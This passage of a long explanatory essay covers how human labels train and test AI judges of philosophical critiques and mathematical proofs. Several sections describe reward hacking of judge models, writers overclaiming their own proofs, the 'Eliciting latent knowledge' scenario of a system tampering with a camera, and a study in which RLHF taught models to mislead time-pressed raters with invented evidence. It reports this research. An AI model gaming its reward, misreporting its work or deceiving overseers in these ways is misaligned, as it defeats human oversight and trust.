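Keeping individual labels is useful only if several people rate an item, which is too expensive to do for every item. A model could help by predicting which items people will dispute. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried this on arguments that crowd workers had tagged with the human values behind them. One argument was that a multi-party system would bring new ideas to the fore, which one reader may connect with equal opportunities for everyone and another with achievement and security. A model trained directly to predict disagreement reached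 an F1 of 0.80. Predicting each worker's tags and then comparing them reached at most 0.36, worse than random guessing at 0.51. If the result carries over to philosophical critiques, a developer could have one person rate most of them and send the likely disputes to a panel.

### Training on the votes

Several studies have tested whether soft labels produce better models than majority labels. In June 2026, Pastor and Oostdijk reported a gain in detecting missing premises or conclusions in their tweets. They trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities from the Dawid-Skene method. On about 150 test tweets, the model trained on probabilities had an F1 of 0.676, compared with 0.647 for the other. It found 71% of the tweets with something missing, up from 61%, a difference of only about five tweets. The two models also used different training objectives, so the labels may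 not explain the whole gain. The researchers called the evidence preliminary.

Their follow-up four months later, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), supports this caution. They trained each kind of model five times. At the usual cut-off of 50%, the soft-label models scored 0.671 and the others scored 0.627. Most of this gap came from the cut-off, because the other models too often reported that something was missing. With a better cut-off they scored 0.662, and the two kinds of label then did equally well at every training set size.

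The votes were more useful for predicting how raters would vote. A model that estimated both which way raters leaned and how divided they would be correctly predicted the exact split of five votes for 23.8% of the tweets, compared with 14.6% for the ordinary soft-label model, but its F1 was no better. For most tweets, two of the five votes came from validators who had already seen the other raters' labels, so independent raters would probably have been more divided.

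In the follow-up, when the other four voters all agreed, one rater still dissented 16.5% of the time and another only 1.4%. The frequent dissenter was just as likely to oppose a unanimous group as a divided one, which suggests the dissent came from a consistent personal standard rather than hesitation over hard cases. A developer who finds such a rater should ask what standard they are using before treating their votes as noise.

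*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, supports the same conclusion. Training on soft labels or on individual raters' labels had a larger effect on which comments the models and people agreed about than on how closely they agreed overall.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round of Learning with Disagreements, a competition to predict how raters disagree, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the inferences from VariErr. Systems predicted the distribution of labels in one task and each rater's label in the other. One team trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then showed it as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible before having it predict the next one. Another team found that information about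 raters' nationality and ethnicity helped most, but warned against relying on it.

A third team tried methods that use more computing power on each answer. Averaging several predictions or taking a vote among them reliably helped, but generating many answers and selecting the best, which works in mathematics, did not. A plausible explanation is that a system can check whether one mathematical answer is better than another, while the goal here is to predict what people said.

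This kind of target leaves out whether raters stand by their labels after review. The competition used VariErr's first-round labels, from before the raters had rejected any. A system could therefore earn credit for predicting that somebody would choose "entailment" for the Jesuits example, even though the rater who chose that label later rejected it.

### Whether votes can bear on truth

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski think that models should learn the full distribution of human judgements. They argue that the task is to reproduce the inferences people make when they read, so if readers split evenly over the parachute, the even split is the correct answer and a single label misdescribes the readers. Supporters can add that a majority label hides uncertainty from the model's users, and that the minority may turn out to be right.

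The opposing view is that truth and validity don't depend on how many people recognise them. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task on which raters disagreed because they struggled to imagine a different scenario. Usually only one label was correct, so the researchers saw no point in preserving the disagreement. Syllogisms also have one correct label, even when most people get it wrong. In the 1983 experiments on belief bias, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

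Much of this dispute comes from using one number for two different things. A soft label can be the share of raters who gave an answer, or the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose that half of all arguments are valid, and that five raters are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. If four of them call an argument valid, the share is 0.80, but the probability that it is valid is

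(0.8⁴ × 0.2) ÷ (0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.2⁴ × 0.8) ≈ 0.98

The two numbers can differ by much more:

| Item | Share who say "valid" or "true" | Probability that it is |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five independent raters say "valid" | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion | 0.71 | 0 |
| The jurors, if raters split evenly between the readings | 0.50 | 1 on one reading, 0 on the other |
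| Compatibilism in the PhilPapers survey | 0.59 | Itself in dispute |

Supporters of soft labels can fairly reply that a majority vote would record the syllogism as "valid" with complete confidence, while a soft label leaves 29% for the right answer. The soft label is less harmful, but it is still a bad label, and a solver can supply a correct one. The share of raters choosing each answer is the right target if a model has to predict how readers will understand a sentence. For validity, these shares are at most evidence, and a developer has to adjust them for the raters' accuracy and for any mistakes the raters are likely to have in common.

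Compatibilism is the hardest case, because philosophers who disagree about it will also disagree about how probable it is. A developer can safely store the 59% as a fact about philosophers and train a model to report the split and the main arguments. Storing 0.59 as the probability that compatibilism is true would make the label depend on who answered the survey. Even if nobody had learned anything new about free will, the number might well fall if the next survey included more philosophers of religion.

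## Training models on the labels

People can't score every answer a model gives during training. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write olympiad proofs, and each training step used 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 2,048 proofs. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed about 90 hours of human work to label 864 proofs, with at least two people per proof. At that rate, labelling the proofs for one training step would take over 200 hours, and training often runs for hundreds of steps.

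Developers therefore usually train a judge model on the human labels and use it to score the output of another model, the writer. The writer makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the writer produces four critiques, and the judge scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, so the writer learns to produce more critiques like the last one. If the judge scored that critique too high, the writer learns to repeat whatever caused the error.

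### A judge trained on LMCA

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applies the first half of this method to philosophical critiques. Models normally rate LMCA critiques by writing out their reasoning, and researchers average several attempts because the ratings vary. Training a model to imitate such reasoning would require experts to write out their own for every critique, which is far more work than giving a score. The researchers avoided this by having the model answer with a single digit:

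1. The prompt presents a position and a critique, and asks for a rating from 0 to 9.
2. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so it also gives one to each digit. The judge's rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities: Σ k · p(k), where p(k) is the probability of digit k. It is the same every time.
3. The training target is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the expert's rating. If the expert gave 0.44, or about 4 on the digit scale, and the bell has a standard deviation of one digit, the target is 40% for 4, 24% each for 3 and 5, 5% each for 2 and 6, and almost nothing for the rest.
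4. Training adjusts the model to reduce −Σ q(k) · log p(k), where q(k) is the target probability. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target.

The bell shape prevents the model from rating a mediocre critique by putting half its probability on 0 (worthless) and half on 9 (excellent). Training that corrected only the weighted average would allow this, because the average of 4.5 would look right. The bell shape also penalises near misses only lightly, which makes sense because the expert's own ratings are uncertain.

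Qwen 3.6-27B, the open model that the researchers later trained, was only slightly less accurate without reasoning. Its ranking error, which measures how badly a model orders critiques of the same position, rose from 0.100 to 0.108. The error of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065. A developer who starts with a stronger model may therefore lose more accuracy by leaving out the reasoning.

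The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained the model for three epochs, or passes through the training set, on each. The test error fell on all five splits. On average, training closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, which was allowed to reason. On one split, they also tried twelve epochs:

| Test error on one split | Before training | After 3 epochs | After 12 epochs |
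|---|---|---|---|
| English critiques | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| The same critiques in Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The test error kept falling even though, after twelve epochs, the model reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly. Such a close fit often means a model has memorised its examples and will do worse on new ones. The longer run also used fewer critiques, 262 instead of 343, because the researchers set some aside to monitor progress. They tried it on only one split, so the final figure could be partly luck.

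An expert can rate 343 critiques in about 57 hours, at ten minutes each. So few examples can hardly teach a model philosophy. It is more plausible, as the researchers propose, that the model could already judge arguments better than its ratings showed, and that training brought this ability out.

### What the judge may have learned

Most of the improvement was on the worst critiques, which the untrained model had often overrated. On one test split, the untrained model scored 29% of the worthless model-written critiques at 0.9 or more, while the trained model scored none of them that high.

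The model might have achieved this by learning to give lower ratings to prose that sounds like a language model's. To check, the researchers tested it on reworded critiques, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. Rewording had hardly affected the ratings even before training, so the exact wording was probably never the main problem. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear. After three epochs, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits, though judging by the table, longer training seems to help.

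These checks make it unlikely that the judge relies on particular phrases. They can't rule out cues that survive rewording and translation, such as many small objections or complaints that a position lacks nuance. Pairs like the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument would be a harder test.

The checks also can't show whether the judge has copied Cooper's biases, because a reworded critique keeps its original rating. The researchers could test for this by comparing the judge with raters whose labels it never saw, preferably philosophers with quite different views.

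### Using the judge to train a writer

The researchers describe training a writer against such a judge as a natural next step, but nobody appears to have published an attempt as of early December 2026. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, with the writer learning to produce critiques that the judge overrates rather than better ones.

The test results don't rule this out. The trained judge gave none of the 58 bad model-written critiques a very high score, but a judge that overrates 5% of such critiques would have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. With that judge, a writer that made 16 bad attempts at a task would have a 56% chance of producing at least one that is overrated (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and training would reinforce that one. The writer will also produce kinds of critiques that the test set lacks, and the judge may do worse on those.

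*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in medicine and science where a judge model checked a writer model's answers against a list of criteria. The better of two judges agreed with a reference panel on 92% of ordinary responses. But the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria that this judge newly marked as met as the writer improved in medicine, and 19–28% in science. The judge was therefore wrong about the writer's apparent progress more often than its overall accuracy would suggest. These shares didn't grow during training, and much of the progress was real.

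Developers could also score new critiques without training a judge. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of an LMCA position, then show a second model the rubric and the position's existing critiques with their human ratings. They report that the second model rates the new critique fairly accurately. They propose this as a way to test models that write critiques, but developers could also train those models on the scores. The existing ratings give the second model a standard for that position, though a model trained on its scores could still learn to produce objections unlike any the experts rated.

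### A judge trained on the Open Proof Corpus

More teams have trained judges of proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues started with R1-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 1,733 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The model wrote an assessment of each proof and received a reward if its verdict matched the human label. They then tested it on 292 proofs of other problems:

| Judge | One attempt | Majority of five attempts |
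|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| After training | 83.8% | 88.1% |

A model could score higher than 90.4%, the rate at which the human judges agreed with each other. Each judge has an estimated error rate of 5%, so a perfect model would match a single judge's labels about 95% of the time.

The gain was much smaller on 560 solutions to undergraduate problems, a type almost absent from the training set. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.0%, and the margins of error overlap. Yang and colleagues later compared the same judge with one they had trained from the same starting model on their own data:

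| Judge | Open Proof Corpus test | Yang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Trained on the Open Proof Corpus | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Trained on Yang and colleagues' data | 75.7% | 76.8% |

Each trained judge did best on the test that resembled its training data. Yang and colleagues designed one of the tests, which favours their judge, but that doesn't explain why the other judge did worse than it had before training.

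One reason may be that judges can learn shortcuts. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule that doesn't check the mathematics scores 65% on the corpus's test. It rejects a proof if the problem mentions a triangle, accepts it if it contains a line of three hyphens, and rejects everything else. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often include such lines. Rejecting every proof would score almost as well, because 64% of the test proofs are incorrect. But a small classifier given only a numerical summary of each problem and proof reached 75%, which is better than the 8-billion-parameter model before training.

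Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a larger model on the corpus and measured its precision, the share of the proofs it accepted that were correct. On recent competition proofs, precision rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested the model on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Precision barely changed, from 60% to 63%, while the share of right solutions that the model accepted fell from 67% to 17%. The model had become much stricter without getting much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They suspect that it had learned to spot proofs that look incomplete, such as those with missing justifications, more than mathematical errors.

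Even an accurate judge can give bad rewards if correct proofs are rare. In one test, GPT-5 assessed 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had serious errors, and GPT-5 rejected 41, so it was right 85% of the time. But a proof-writing model trained on those verdicts would have received rewards only for the seven wrong proofs that GPT-5 accepted.

### Scoring the criticisms as well

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that writes proofs together with a model that judges them, called a verifier. The company collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.

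The verifier lists a proof's faults and then gives its own score. If its answer has the right format, its reward is

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier gets half the reward if it gives a score of 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5, and no reward if the expert scored the proof 0.

A verifier can earn the full reward without finding the real flaw in a proof. Suppose an expert gives 0 to the proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, because step 3 generalises from three cases. A verifier could accept step 3, wrongly object to the factorisation in step 1, and still earn the full reward because it also gave 0. A writer that tried to fix its proofs using such criticism would change the parts that were right.

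To close the loophole, experts also scored the verifier's criticisms 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the faults were real and justified the verifier's score for the proof. Shao and colleagues used these labels to train a second checker, the meta-verifier, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The verifier now gets little or no reward for giving the right score but inventing a flaw. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier produced these quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it, so the true gain may be smaller.

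*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a stricter version of this idea. Its meta-verifier is given the expert's labels for the proof and must judge the verifier strictly against them, without grading the proof again. Every reward is therefore based on human labels, but the method can't score criticisms of a proof that no expert has labelled.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier then scored the work of the writer. Shao and colleagues noticed that a writer asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had the writer follow each proof with a self-assessment, and rewarded both:

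reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The proof score comes from the verifier, and the quality score from the meta-verifier. If the self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| The writer's proof | Proof score | Own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the writer claims so | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Has a small gap, and the writer admits it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
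| Has a small gap, but the writer claims it is perfect | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed, and the writer admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed, but the writer claims it is perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The writer always earns more reward by being honest, but it earns even more for a better proof, so it does best to find and repair flaws before it answers. This addresses a fault that Dekoninck and colleagues found in earlier models, which almost never reported that they had failed to solve a problem.

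Human experts graded the final system's best proofs, so its results don't depend on its own verifier. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computing power on each problem, revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of rounds.

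### Replacing the experts with automatic labels

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. At first, Shao and colleagues gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to help them. They noticed that the experts' remaining task, checking whether an alleged flaw was real, was what the meta-verifier already did. They therefore automated the labelling:

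1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times. An analysis counts only if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no alleged flaw survives, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

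In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels matched expert judgements well, but give no figure.

Repeating the analysis works very well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw each time, 64 independent attempts will find it 99.9% of the time. But if it never detects a certain kind of flaw, more attempts don't help, and the proof gets a label of 1. That label then trains the verifier to treat such proofs as correct.

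Moshkov and colleagues found a flaw of this kind at the 2026 olympiad. Their system used a reward much like DeepSeek's, but without the self-assessment part, and reached the gold-medal threshold with 30 points out of 42. Its own verifier and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had both estimated about 32. Both had given too much credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders awarded one point each. In an earlier test, the system accepted a proof with an invalid symmetry argument after 16 favourable judgements, although a counterexample refuted the result. Eight further judgements from another version of the model also gave the proof full marks.

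Requiring unanimity removes many other errors. In that test, requiring all 16 judgements to be favourable let through about 1% of the proofs that the jury considered wrong, compared with 17% when 14 out of 16 were enough. But the unanimous rule also rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. A dataset labelled with such a rule would be clean but skewed, with few of the difficult proofs that a judge can learn the most from.

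### Spot checks instead of full labelling

Yang and colleagues also relied on unanimity, but had people check some of the models' judgements. Three models made a total of five judgements on each proof, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They sorted these proofs into 30 groups by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the instructions it had received. People checked a small sample from each group in three rounds, and the team discarded the whole group if agreement with the models fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

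Eighteen groups passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. They were combined with reference solutions, some marked student work and deliberately useless proofs to form a training set of 20,904 examples. The checks took less than 100 hours, while Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

The largest judge improved from 72.5% to 82.4% on proofs that people had labelled. Going by its results for each type of error, the smallest judge still rejected only about 57% of flawed proofs. It would be risky to use a judge that accepts so many flawed proofs to train a model to write proofs.

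*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from the proof checker Lean instead of from people. A model wrote each step of a proof in English together with a formal version, without seeing Lean's response. Steps before the first one that Lean rejected counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. A second model removed proofs that had failed only because of the formal language. This produced 152,005 step labels.

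A small model trained on these labels beat the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels in four of five tests. PRM800K covers problems with short answers, so the advantage may come partly from training on proofs. The error labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labeled as relying on an unjustified assumption and judged 13 of them sound. The formal version of a good step can fail for a technical reason, and the second model doesn't always detect this.

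Later projects can also benefit from labels collected for earlier ones. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write proofs. It first imitated 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then practised on problems while a small judge model scored its proofs using marking schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro. No person graded its training proofs, but the experts who had labelled proofs for DeepSeek influenced it through the proofs it imitated.

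| System | What it learned to do | Human labels for training | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA judge | Rate critiques | 262–343 critiques | None |
| Open Proof Corpus judge | Judge proofs | 1,733 proofs | None |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Judge and write proofs | Proofs and criticisms, number not given | All new labels in the last two rounds |
| ProofVerifier | Judge proofs | Under 100 hours of spot checks, plus marked student work | Most of 20,904 examples |
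| LeanPRM | Judge steps of proofs | None | 152,005 steps |
| QED-Nano | Write proofs | None | Scores for attempts at about 5,000 problems |

### Why proofs are easier than philosophy

Among the projects in the table that relied only on human labels, the LMCA judge needed the fewest. This doesn't show that philosophy is an easier subject, because the judge learned only to rate existing critiques. The difficulty comes when a writer starts producing new critiques and the judge needs new labels to rate them accurately.

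DeepSeek's automatic labelling works because checking an alleged flaw in a proof is easier than finding it. Once someone points out that step 3 generalises from three cases, any competent reader can see the problem. Some philosophical mistakes are just as easy to check, including the claim that Aunt Dahlia's first premise contains an "ought". But four specialists disagreed widely about the critique comparing a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs, so a meta-verifier trained on their labels would have no settled answer to learn.

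The rule that a proof is correct if no objection survives also doesn't carry over to ethics. Able critics can raise a serious objection to every major ethical theory, including utilitarianism, so if a single confirmed objection gave a position the lowest score, all of these theories would get a 0. Labels for critiques avoid part of this problem because they measure how much an objection weakens a position, but the method then has to estimate a degree instead of looking for a fatal error.

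Mathematics also has independent checks that can expose a judge's blind spots. Olympiad graders, counterexamples and the proof checker Lean might each catch a mistake that every language model makes. If every model overrated a certain kind of philosophical argument, only people could discover the error, and they would have to disagree with the models and perhaps also with the experts who supplied the labels.

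A developer who wants to train a writer of philosophical arguments should therefore expect to need experts in every round of training. This needn't be very expensive, since rating 300 new critiques at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours. The experts should concentrate on the critiques the judge scores highest, because training reinforces the judge's mistakes there. They should also record why each overrated critique fails. If the reason can be demonstrated, a meta-verifier may learn to catch the same mistake elsewhere. If the reason rests on an intuition that other experts reject, the critique belongs with the disputed items, and the writer shouldn't be rewarded or penalised for it.

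## Testing what a trained model has learned

A judge model that agrees with its raters on nearly every new item may have learned to recognise good reasoning or to predict what raters say. Both kinds of model give the same answer wherever the raters are right, so a high score against human labels can't show which kind a developer has.

A truth-telling model and a rater-predicting model give different answers about an argument concluding that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The truth-telling model labels the argument invalid, which is correct. The rater-predicting model labels it valid, because people in the belief-bias experiments accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one.

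An ordinary test, scored against human labels, favours a model that predicts what raters will say over one that judges validity correctly. Suppose raters label 1,000 arguments and belief bias leads them to mislabel 50. Measured against their labels, a model that is always right scores 95%, and one that perfectly predicts the raters scores 100%.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video would also look good if a thief took the diamond and tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

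The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Training could produce a "direct translator", which puts the system's own picture of events into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

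| Scene | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief visibly takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it, but the camera still shows it | Still there | Gone | Still there |

The training data contains only scenes like the first two, so both reporters fit it perfectly. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares the outcome of training to a coin flip. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes. Careful labelling removes the simulator's advantage but doesn't give the translator one.

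Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the system already has an understanding of the scene to translate. They look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they show that training could go wrong but don't estimate how often it would. They also chose questions about plain facts, and it is much less clear that a model "knows" the answer to a question such as whether utilitarianism is true.

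### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model better at fooling people. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers checked the answers against those of readers without a time limit, and the programs against full sets of software tests.

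For the stories, one model learned from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments, and another learned from a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
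| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first column, raters were wrong more often than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often.

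The main objection comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models hadn't seen the stories, so they couldn't check the answers. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right ones.

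Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward. They restored the stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the version with the specific reward.

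A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software often cuts long texts, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the specific reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long document.

The story results are poor evidence about ordinary training, as the critics say, but they show what can happen when the source of the reward can't check an answer. A rater with three minutes and no sources is in the same position. The programming result is more reliable. The software had also cut about a third of the task descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of that effect.

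### Items with known or later answers

The most direct test uses items that the developer knows raters get wrong, such as believable but invalid syllogisms or proofs with planted flaws that raters tend to miss. Many raters must make the same mistake. No model can predict a single tired rater's slip, so a model that had learned to predict raters' labels would probably still get that item right.

A wrong answer on such an item doesn't prove that the model copies raters, because the item may just be too hard for it. Matched items help distinguish these two explanations. If a model correctly rejects 90% of invalid arguments about blips and wugs, but only 50% of arguments with the same forms and believable conclusions, then believability must be responsible for the difference, since the model can handle the logic.

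These tests can only check for mistakes that somebody has already found. A model that predicts careful logicians' judgments would pass every syllogism test but could still copy a mistake that all living philosophers share.

Questions about future events avoid this limit, because nobody knows the answers when the raters give their labels. The developer asks both the raters and the model for probabilities of events in the coming year, then looks at the questions on which most raters were confident and wrong. A model that has learned to predict the raters' answers will have made the same mistakes. The test needs hundreds of questions, because even a good forecaster may be wrong about a single event through bad luck.

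Developers can shorten the wait for answers by using a model whose training data stop at a past date. Forethought suggests models that have seen nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Developers could check, for example, whether a model trained only on text from before 1940 merely repeats geologists' rejection of continental drift. Such models are hard to make. Web pages change after publication and can reveal later events. One team solved this by using only a few sites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. Going back a century would also require a lot of artificial text, and the models that generate it have been trained on text about what happened later.

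### From easy items to hard ones

Another test is to train a model on items that raters label reliably and then evaluate it on harder ones. The developer needs answers to the harder items from another source, such as a proof checker or experts with unlimited time. If the model correctly answers items that ordinary raters get wrong, it has learned more than the raters' labeling habits.

The evidence on transfer from easy to hard problems is mixed. Some work from 2024 found that models trained on easy problems did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found limited transfer, both from easy to hard problems and from hard to easy ones. But it measured difficulty by how well models do, and a problem that is hard for a model may be easy for a human rater.

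Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too kind. They tested easy-to-hard training alongside unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw correct answers out of a model without any outside labels. Their datasets made the task harder in one of three ways:

- Some other feature of the items stood out more than their truth.
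- One answer was much more common than the other in training.
- Some items had no well-defined answer that the model could give.

No method did reliably well under any of the three conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. All three conditions are likely in philosophy, where a critique's political side may be easier to detect than its logic, bad critiques may outnumber good ones, and some disputes may have no settled answer.

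*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows how the first condition can make a method fail completely. The researchers decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Without labels, the method did no better than guessing, since the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. If a developer and a model differ on what "sound" means, the developer still needs human labels to convey the difference.

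Success on hard items is also only as informative as their answer key. If more careful experts wrote the key, a model can pass by predicting their answers.

### Checking a model against itself

A consistency check needs no answer key. Cooper and colleagues built one called ACCoRD, which asks separate copies of a model for probabilities or preferences and checks whether the answers fit together. One of its rules is

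P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

because every situation in which A and B are both true is also one in which A is true. Let A be "people sometimes act freely" and B be "earlier causes determine every action". If a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and "A and B" a probability of 0.7, at least one answer is wrong. The two answers together must be off by at least 0.2, whatever the right probabilities are. Compatibilists and their opponents can both accept this verdict.

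ACCoRD contains close to 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, all written by models and checked automatically. The researchers also approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards a model's published score.

A model can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. A geologist in 1940 might have given continental drift a probability of 0.02, and drift and a particular cause of it a probability of 0.01. These numbers are consistent, but the first is far too low. A model that answers 0.5 to everything also satisfies the rule above, though it breaks the rule that P(A and B) and P(A and not B) must add to P(A).

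Human labels can also be consistent but wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, five people labelled examples from a task that language models do much better than people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test items, so a model that copied them would pass a consistency check despite its errors.

Failing the check is therefore more informative than passing it. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default. The check can also expose a rater-predictor if the raters often break the rules, since a model that copies them will break the rules too.

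### Reading truth from a model's activations

All these tests look at a model's answers. Another approach looks at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers have a model read statements that people have labelled true or false, record the activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels. The simplest kind computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

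where the h's are the activations and the w's are weights that the probe learns. Researchers call the direction that these weights define a "truth direction". If it generalises, it might reveal that a model represents a claim as false while asserting it.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe usually scores false statements above true ones.

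Probes often do very well on statements like those they were trained on, so it is important to test whether they transfer to other kinds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU's exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes failed to transfer to very different tasks, and concluded that models have several incompatible representations of truth.

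A network processes text in a series of layers, and part of the conflict may come from which layers researchers examine. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on negated versions. Probes from some early layers were almost perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both well.

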